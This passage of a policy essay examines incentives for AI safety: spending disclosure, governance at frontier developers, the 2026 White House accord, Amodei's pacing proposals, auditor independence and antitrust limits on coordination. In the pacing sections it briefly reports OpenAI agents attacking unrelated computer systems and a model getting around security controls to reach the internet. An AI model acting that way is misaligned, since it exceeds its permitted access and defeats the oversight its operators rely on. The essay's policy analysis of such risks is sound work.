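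| Security against theft of models | 200 | Other research | Safety |
| Filters against misuse | 120 | Other research | Safety |
| Remaining research | 5,280 | Other research | Other research |
| Computing power for final training runs | 4,000 | Other research | Production cost, left out |
| Published safety share | | 400 / 10,000 = 4% | 720 / 6,000 = 12% |

Birch appears three times as careful, although the two companies do the same work. Its broader definition of safety alone would have produced a figure of 7.2%, and its narrower definition of research alone would have produced 6.7%. Each choice looks defensible, but their effects multiply. A regulator would have to specify both definitions, probably with a list of activities.

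Work that serves both safety and products is the hardest to classify. Suppose $600 million of the remaining research spending goes to training models to follow instructions faithfully. Birch's share would be 17% if it counted half of that as safety and 22% if it counted all of it. No fraction is clearly right, so developers could report this work on a separate line and leave it out of the main figure. Readers could then see both amounts, and nobody would gain by arguing about the split.

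A developer's reported safety share also depends on what it is a share of. A share of research spending varies with the price of chips, which can change sharply, while a share of staff leaves out computing power. A share of the computing power used for research would show most directly whether safety teams get what they need, and developers could calculate it from their own records of which team used which chips. But some safety work, such as reviewing suspicious accounts, uses few chips, so a developer should probably report shares of spending and staff as well. Computing power used to serve customers should be excluded from the total, because otherwise the safety share would fall whenever the developer attracted more customers.

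An accountant can confirm that a developer paid a salary or rented a data center, but not that the work made a model safer. An audit would also need technical specialists to examine a sample of projects. The emissions program did not require outside auditors. Facilities certified their own reports, the EPA ran automatic checks, and false reports could bring fines of up to $37,500 a day, though Tomar notes that the agency had never taken enforcement action. But the EPA prescribed how to measure emissions, using methods that ranged from calculations based on the fuel burned to continuous monitoring at the largest sources. Regulators have no comparable method for measuring safety research.

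The figure should cover resources that teams used, because a pledge like the one OpenAI made in 2023 can go unfulfilled. It should also cover at least a year. One large training run could halve a quarter's safety share without affecting anyone on the safety team, and managers might move work between quarters to hit a target, as companies seem to do to meet earnings forecasts. Publishing a three-year average beside the annual figure would smooth out such swings. Release delays need a separate entry because they don't count as an expense. A developer could report the time between the end of each model's training and its release, and how much of that time was for safety.

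Even under fixed rules, a developer could raise its figure without doing more safety work. Alder could raise its share from 4% to 6% by moving $200 million of computing power and staff to alignment, or by persuading its auditor to count existing security work as safety. Requiring developers to restate earlier years whenever they reclassify something would expose the reclassification, because the earlier figures would rise too. Wasteful spending, such as giving a safety team chips it can't use, is harder to prevent. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of competing tasks predicts this problem, since spending is easier to measure than the quality of the work.

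### When the average becomes a target

The most serious objection to publishing safety spending is that the average could become a target and give the most careful developers an excuse to cut back. The household energy experiment offers some evidence for this, since people who used less electricity than their neighbours tended to use more after learning the average. The city managers' pay cuts also show that disclosing a high figure can lead to cuts even when the job justifies the figure. The emissions study offers evidence against the objection, but its facilities could save money by copying the best performers, whereas developers would have to spend more.

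The three-developer model described earlier shows what would have to be true for the leader not to relax. Publication would make it easier to notice a developer that differs from its peers, which raises g, the penalty for standing out. It might also lower k, the loss of standing that comes with each extra point of safety share, if some readers prefer safer developers. Let d be the distance between the share that the most careful developer would choose on its own and the average of such shares. If g starts at zero, publication leaves the leader's share at least as high as before only if k falls by

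d × g / (1 + g)

In the earlier example, d and k were both 3, and raising g from 0 to 1 cut the leader's share from 9% to 7.5%. To keep the leader at 9%, k would have to fall by 1.5, half its original value. If k fell by 2, the three shares would be 6.5%, 8% and 9.5%, up from 3%, 6% and 9%. Every developer would therefore spend more only if readers of the figure cared a good deal about safety.

A cut in safety investment by the most careful developer could still be worth accepting if the least careful developer increased its investment by the same amount. The first safety researchers a company hires probably prevent more harm than the last few, so this shift should reduce the total danger when the two developers' models are equally capable. It could increase the danger if the most careful developer also has the most powerful model.

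Developers could publish their safety outcomes, as mine owners do, instead of their safety spending. The outcomes could include incidents, dangerous behavior that outside testers found, and how long the developer took to fix it. A developer with an unusually good record would have no reason to let it slip, whereas one with unusually high spending might see the excess as avoidable. But a developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that hardly looks, and could appear more dangerous. Giving every developer the same outside tests would reduce this problem. Outcomes also provide little information about the risk of the worst accidents, because these are so rare.

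Another remedy is to publish a standard that is higher than the average. Take the four developers from the first example, with safety shares of 2%, 4%, 8% and 10%. If each moves halfway to the average of 6%, the shares become 4%, 5%, 7% and 8%, and the average stays at 6%. If each instead moves halfway to a published standard of 10%, the shares become 6%, 7%, 9% and 10%, and the average rises to 8%. The standard shouldn't be defined as the highest current share, because the leader could then lower it by cutting its own safety spending. A regulator would have to choose a fixed number, but nobody knows what share would make advanced AI safe. The AI Safety Index avoids this difficulty because it sets no spending target.

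If developers reported only to a regulator, the most careful ones would have no published average to drift towards. Secrecy would also hide some commercial information. Anyone who knew Alder's research budget and its safety share could work out that it spends $9.6 billion on everything else, and according to race models, developers may take more risks when they can see that a rival is close. But Tomar found no significant fall in emissions while facilities reported to the EPA alone. That result is less certain than the fall after publication, because he had to estimate emissions from before the program began. The EPA also used the reports to gather information, and a regulator that could order a developer to spend more might have a greater effect.

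The emissions program also suggests a compromise. A regulator could collect spending figures in confidence for two years, correct the definitions, and then publish the figures. Researchers would then have a baseline for judging whether publication changed the average or the spread of spending. If the most careful developers started to spend less, the regulator could switch to publishing outcomes or a fixed standard.

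### A prospectus for the public

Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that a prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but not the harm a company's products could do to everyone else. He wants Anthropic to file a second document, which he calls a Public Risk Statement, to cover that harm.

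He bases the proposal partly on a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. It records who bore each harm and whether a remedy exists. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, and a doctor in Poland who relied too much on an algorithm and became less skilled. He found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. The new statement would have to explain who checks an AI system's work, and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

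Delaware law already requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic's disclosures so far describe its efforts rather than their results. Disclosing a safety budget would have the same limitation, because spending is also a measure of effort.

The proposal would fill a gap, since Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' filings rarely mention harms to society. It also avoids creating an average that careful developers could lower their efforts to match. But the examples are mostly everyday harms that different organisations caused with different systems, and a statement based on them might contain little about catastrophic risks and allow little comparison between developers. If Anthropic were the only developer to file one, it would also give critics more material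 about Anthropic than about its less open rivals.

Anthropic told investors that its statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes. It also warned that its positions on AI safety and regulation could bring political backlash or unusually harsh treatment by regulators, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. A developer with such concerns would probably fill a voluntary statement with cautious generalities. For disclosure to be useful, every frontier developer would need to answer the same specific questions, and those that answer honestly would need some legal protection.

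## Company governance and rules that bind every developer

Disclosure changes what investors, staff and rivals can see about a developer. Company governance can change how much power these groups have over the developer, and an industry-wide rule can change what it loses by being careful.

### Protection from shareholders

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must generally put shareholders first, while directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh its public purpose and the people it affects. A board that holds back a model for more tests therefore has a stronger defense if a shareholder sues over lost sales. But Delaware law doesn't fix how much weight safety should get, and only shareholders can sue over the balance. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is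 less. A company can also give up the status, as xAI had done by May 2024, according to CNBC.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust adds protection by choosing a majority of the company's directors, whom shareholders can't remove, even after a slow quarter. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, so they should not lose money if the share price falls. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the head of a national security think tank.

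However, the trustees choose directors and don't divide computing power between teams. Mowshowitz thinks the trust serves good corporate governance rather than AI safety. He also concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule it. If so, the trust's independence depends partly on employees, who own shares and compare their employer with its rivals.

Anthropic's seven founders control most other matters through a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote. New stock can't dilute it, and it has no claim on profits. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use it, its votes follow the split among public shareholders, who then in effect decide. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

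A delayed model could still cost the founders money, even though they can't lose a vote over it. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth some $23 billion at the first day's closing price, and has pledged to give away 80%. The remaining 48 million shares would be worth $4.7 billion at that price, so a 10% fall would cost each founder roughly $470 million.

OpenAI's safeguard is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them. When this structure took effect in October 2025, the foundation owned about 26% of the company. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a commitment that directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. But nearly the same people sat on the foundation's and the company's boards, so the foundation could provide little independent review of the company's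 decisions.

Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX control the shareholder vote through shares with extra voting rights, so they can overrule impatient shareholders without relying on a trust or a public purpose.

### What voting control leaves untouched

A company protected from its investors can still lose customers and researchers to rivals. In the three-developer model, k is the loss of standing for each extra point of safety share. Suppose that k is 3, with investors accounting for 1 point and customers and staff for the other 2. A founder who would prefer a safety share of 12% chooses 9% under the full pressure, and only 10% with complete protection from investors.

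OpenAI's history shows how strong pressure from staff can be. In 2023 its charity's board dismissed Altman, which it had the legal power to do without any investor's permission. But the board needed people to run the company, and Altman was back within days of his employees' threat to follow him to Microsoft.

Voting control also protects founders who care little about safety. Suppose a developer fears differing from an industry average of 6% in safety spending, and the strength of that fear, g, is 1. A founder who would prefer 12% then spends 9%, while one who would prefer 2% spends 4%. If voting control removes the fear altogether, the first founder spends 12% and the second spends 2%. Shields such as voting control should therefore widen the differences between developers, and their effect on average spending depends on who holds them.

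Anthropic, Meta and xAI all have founders in charge, but their grades in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index were C+, D+ and F. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic's special founder share came later, but founder control is compatible with very different attitudes to safety.

Studies of companies with more than one class of share measure the effect on shareholders rather than on safety. According to figures compiled by Jay Ritter of the University of Florida and reported by Lichtenberg, technology companies that went public with multiple share classes since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points. But founders of unusually promising companies can insist on keeping control, so the share structure may not have caused the difference.

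*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) found that American companies were worth less when insiders had more votes relative to their share of the profits. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) found that as the gap between insiders' votes and their share of the profits widened, chief executives received higher pay and made more acquisitions that hurt shareholders. This gap will be very wide at Anthropic, whose founders together own about 10% of the company and will own about 2% once they have kept their pledges, while still holding 50.1% of the vote.

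Both findings suggest that protected managers pursue their own aims at shareholders' expense. The effect on the public may be good or bad, since a founder's aims could include a larger safety team as easily as an expensive acquisition.

### Paying managers for safety

A board can also reward managers for safety directly. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) found that large American companies focused more on the long term and reduced their emissions after tying executives' pay to social and environmental goals. However, companies that adopt such pay may already have been planning to improve, and emissions are much easier to measure than the risk of a rare disaster.

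Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, where an explosion in April 2010 killed 11 people and began the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. The company later told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, because its overall injury rate was low, and paid its executives part of their safety bonuses. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families. An AI developer that paid managers for reducing everyday failures could make the same mistake of rewarding them for safety despite a catastrophe.

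A board could instead withhold pay for years and cancel it after a disaster, but this creates only a small incentive when the risk is small. Suppose an executive will receive $10 million in ten years unless the company causes a disaster first, and that cutting safety work raises the annual risk from 1% to 1.12%. The cut lowers the executive's chance of being paid from 90.4% to 89.3%, an expected loss of about $110,000. The executive still gains from the cut if faster work raises the value of their shares by more than that.

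Paying executives later weakens their temptation to prop up this quarter's share price, a temptation that Edmans, Fang and Lewellen linked to slower investment growth. It has no effect on customers, and little on a founder with billions of dollars in shares. Mark Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 a year and no bonus, so Meta's board has almost no pay to withhold from him.

### Reserving a third of research budgets for safety

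A rule that binds every developer avoids the main weakness of acting alone, because no developer falls behind rivals by obeying it. Some of these rules lower the reward for being ahead, while others only change how developers spend their money as they compete.

In their 2024 article in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the most powerful models, halt their development if dangerous abilities appeared, and hold developers responsible for harm they could have foreseen and prevented.

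If the law required developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, the cost of complying would depend heavily on accounting. For example, the invented companies Alder and Birch do identical work but define safety and research differently, so Alder would have to move $2.9 billion into safety and Birch only $1.3 billion.

A spending floor would still raise safety budgets at the least careful developers, and it would protect a safety team from a chief executive who wanted its chips for the next model. But the developer with the best model would win the same customers as before. Developers may also go faster if safety work makes speed less dangerous. For this reason, a fivefold rise in the safety share had little effect in Gan's model while developers kept racing.

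### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
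- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord, which Trump called morally binding, creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as evidence that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

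As Gan's model implied, the accord may raise spending on safety but leaves the reward for getting ahead as large as before. It also can't reassure rivals that they can safely slow down, because the auditors' reports go to the company's own directors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm needs to learn about its rival's progress in time to respond.

The public would have supported more than a voluntary pact. In a poll taken that month, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police safety, but named no members.

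### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

On 12 September, two weeks before the accord, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

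He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each developer with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal and has since begun working with outside evaluators.

Altman, Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft expressed support within hours, according to Parekh, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. A developer gives up little by supporting a common limit until somebody proposes a binding one.

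Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises them:

- Developers would assess a model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government or licensed testers could block a model's training or release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier developer.
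- A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- A developer could not train or release models beyond set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period in the proposed law is 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own is 14 days, during which its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei explaining that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately improving its successor and gives researchers more time to study it.

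A fixed wait matters more as development gets faster. Suppose that each model takes 90 days to help produce the next, and that all progress stops during the wait. A 14-day wait then cuts the number of new models from about 4.1 a year to 3.5, and a 60-day wait cuts it to 2.4. If each model takes only 30 days, the number falls from about 12 a year to 8 with a 14-day wait and to 4 with a 60-day wait. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models.

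Anthropic has also transferred dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 others are now moving to safety. These transfers are among the few public signs of a frontier developer increasing its safety investment by taking resources directly from capability work, though Anthropic hasn't said how large its capability and safety teams were before the transfers or how large they are after them.

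Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial". In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose its place at the front. In Gan's calibration, though, if one of three evenly matched developers falls six weeks behind, its chance of winning the prize drops only from 33% to 31%.

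OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls and gained internet access, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei said that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the delay came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates, once the company's closest allies. The criticism may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic had also been arguing for a slower pace since September.

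The day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also defended competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power. Reece thinks Amodei is more concerned about how fast AI improves, and OpenAI about how much smarter than people it becomes.

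Congress had not enacted Amodei's five principles by early December 2026. The Senate proposal to let the federal government block unsafe models overlaps with his principle on testing, but negotiators were still discussing it. Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions, with the balance of power in Washington about to shift. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed. Mowshowitz agrees, although he considers even the safety standards Anthropic aspires to badly inadequate.

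### Who checks the developers

The sharpest criticism of Amodei's September proposal concerns who would enforce it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that every part of the proposal benefits Anthropic and that the company can revise it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Amodei compares evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires them to.

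Pay can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who earns a fifth of that has a strong reason to apply to work there, and one who earns as much may depend on Anthropic's money. METR, which Amodei names as a possible evaluator, also advised Anthropic on its first safety policy.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that such dependence matters and that a regulator can reduce it. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) randomly selected some plants for a system in which a central fund paid the auditors, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a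 plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

A regulator could collect a fee from every frontier developer and use it to pay and assign evaluators in the same way. The regulator would still have to find enough people who understand the models, and a test of a model's intentions is much harder to repeat than a measurement of smoke.

### Which rules lower the reward for being ahead

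| Rule | Does it lower the reward for being ahead? | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending floor | No | Loose definitions, or faster racing |
| Limit on speed | Yes, if a lead becomes less useful | Secret training, or developers outside the rule |
| Liability | Only when a model does harm | Harm that the company can't pay for |
| Outside audit | Only if a failed audit blocks a model | Auditors who depend on the developer |

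A waiting period lowers the reward for building a better model because the developer can't immediately use it to extend its lead. Amodei's version applies to models that advance the frontier, so the leader would have to wait while followers caught up. This counts against the charge that the plan simply serves Anthropic, which is at or near the front. A rule that froze every developer's current position would suit a leader much better.

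Under OpenAI's proposed limit on how far AI may surpass people, developers would still compete to reach the limit first, but the leader would then have to stop until the limit rose, and its rivals could catch up. If regulators raised the limit only when safety improved, every developer would also have a reason to invest in the safety research that would let it resume development.

Amodei's capability thresholds would make developers compete on safety too, since a developer without adequate safeguards couldn't release its best model. In the three-developer model, this could lower k or even make it negative. The danger is that developers, like Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers, would work on whatever the test measured and neglect the rest, so a threshold's value depends on how well its test measures safety.

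Liability makes a developer pay for harm to others, so it gives the developer a reason to consider outsiders but doesn't reduce the prize for winning. Caskey and Ozel found that earnings pressure had a weaker link with injuries where injuries raised insurance costs more, which suggests that charging companies for harm can work. But a company can't pay more than it is worth, and its value would probably collapse after a catastrophe. Proving which developer's carelessness caused the harm could also take years. Amodei wants developers to remain liable even if they obey every safety rule, and he and Mowshowitz agree that liability alone isn't enough.

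Audits and speed limits work better together. Auditors can check a company's controls, but without a speed limit the company is still racing. Companies can easily evade a limit if no one audits them, because much of the relevant training happens before outsiders see a model.

### Agreements between rivals

Developers could agree to slow down without waiting for a law, but American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that share a test for biological weapons risks can still compete on everything else. An agreement to delay the release of better models looks more like a cartel limiting its output, and a good purpose may not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

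Rivals can also agree to delay safety measures. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. An agreement among AI developers not to outdo each other on safeguards would do similar damage, and outsiders might struggle to tell it apart from responsible coordination.

Amodei acknowledged in a September essay that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Nine days later, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Public support for the same idea doesn't prove an agreement, since companies may lawfully act alike if each decides for itself. But the risk of a lawsuit discourages the detailed discussions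 that an effective limit would need. Even a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same could attract regulators' attention as an invitation to collude.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both more regulation and the freedom to agree on limits with each other (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

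Some lawyers think the companies need no antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already permits more joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether the law also permits companies to slow the release of new capabilities, which is the harder case.

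A legal limit on the pace of AI development would avoid most of the problem with a private agreement among the leading companies, because each company would be obeying the government rather than bargaining with its rivals. The government could also hear from smaller companies and customers before setting the terms. A private agreement gives neither group a say, so it is reasonable to suspect the leaders of trying to keep out competitors, even if their fears about safety are sincere.

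### Developers abroad

No Chinese or European developer signed the White House accord, and American law can't easily control how a company trains models in another country. A government can set conditions for selling models in its own market, as the European Union does for foreign developers. Companies that want customers there have a reason to comply, but those that serve their home market or publish models for anyone to download have much less reason to do so.

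Amodei opposes a complete halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If each developer released two frontier models a year and waited 60 to 90 days after training each one, it would wait four to six months a year in total. If those waits delayed progress day for day, a six-month lead could disappear in little more than a year, while a twelve-month lead would last two or three years.

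He therefore combines the speed limit with tighter chip export controls, which would slow Chinese developers too, and with an attempt at coordination. The White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help both governments respond to an accident, but verifying a speed limit would require access to data centers that neither government now gives the other. Export controls don't require China's consent, but if Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are right about concentrated markets, a Chinese developer with fewer chips might progress more slowly and take less care.
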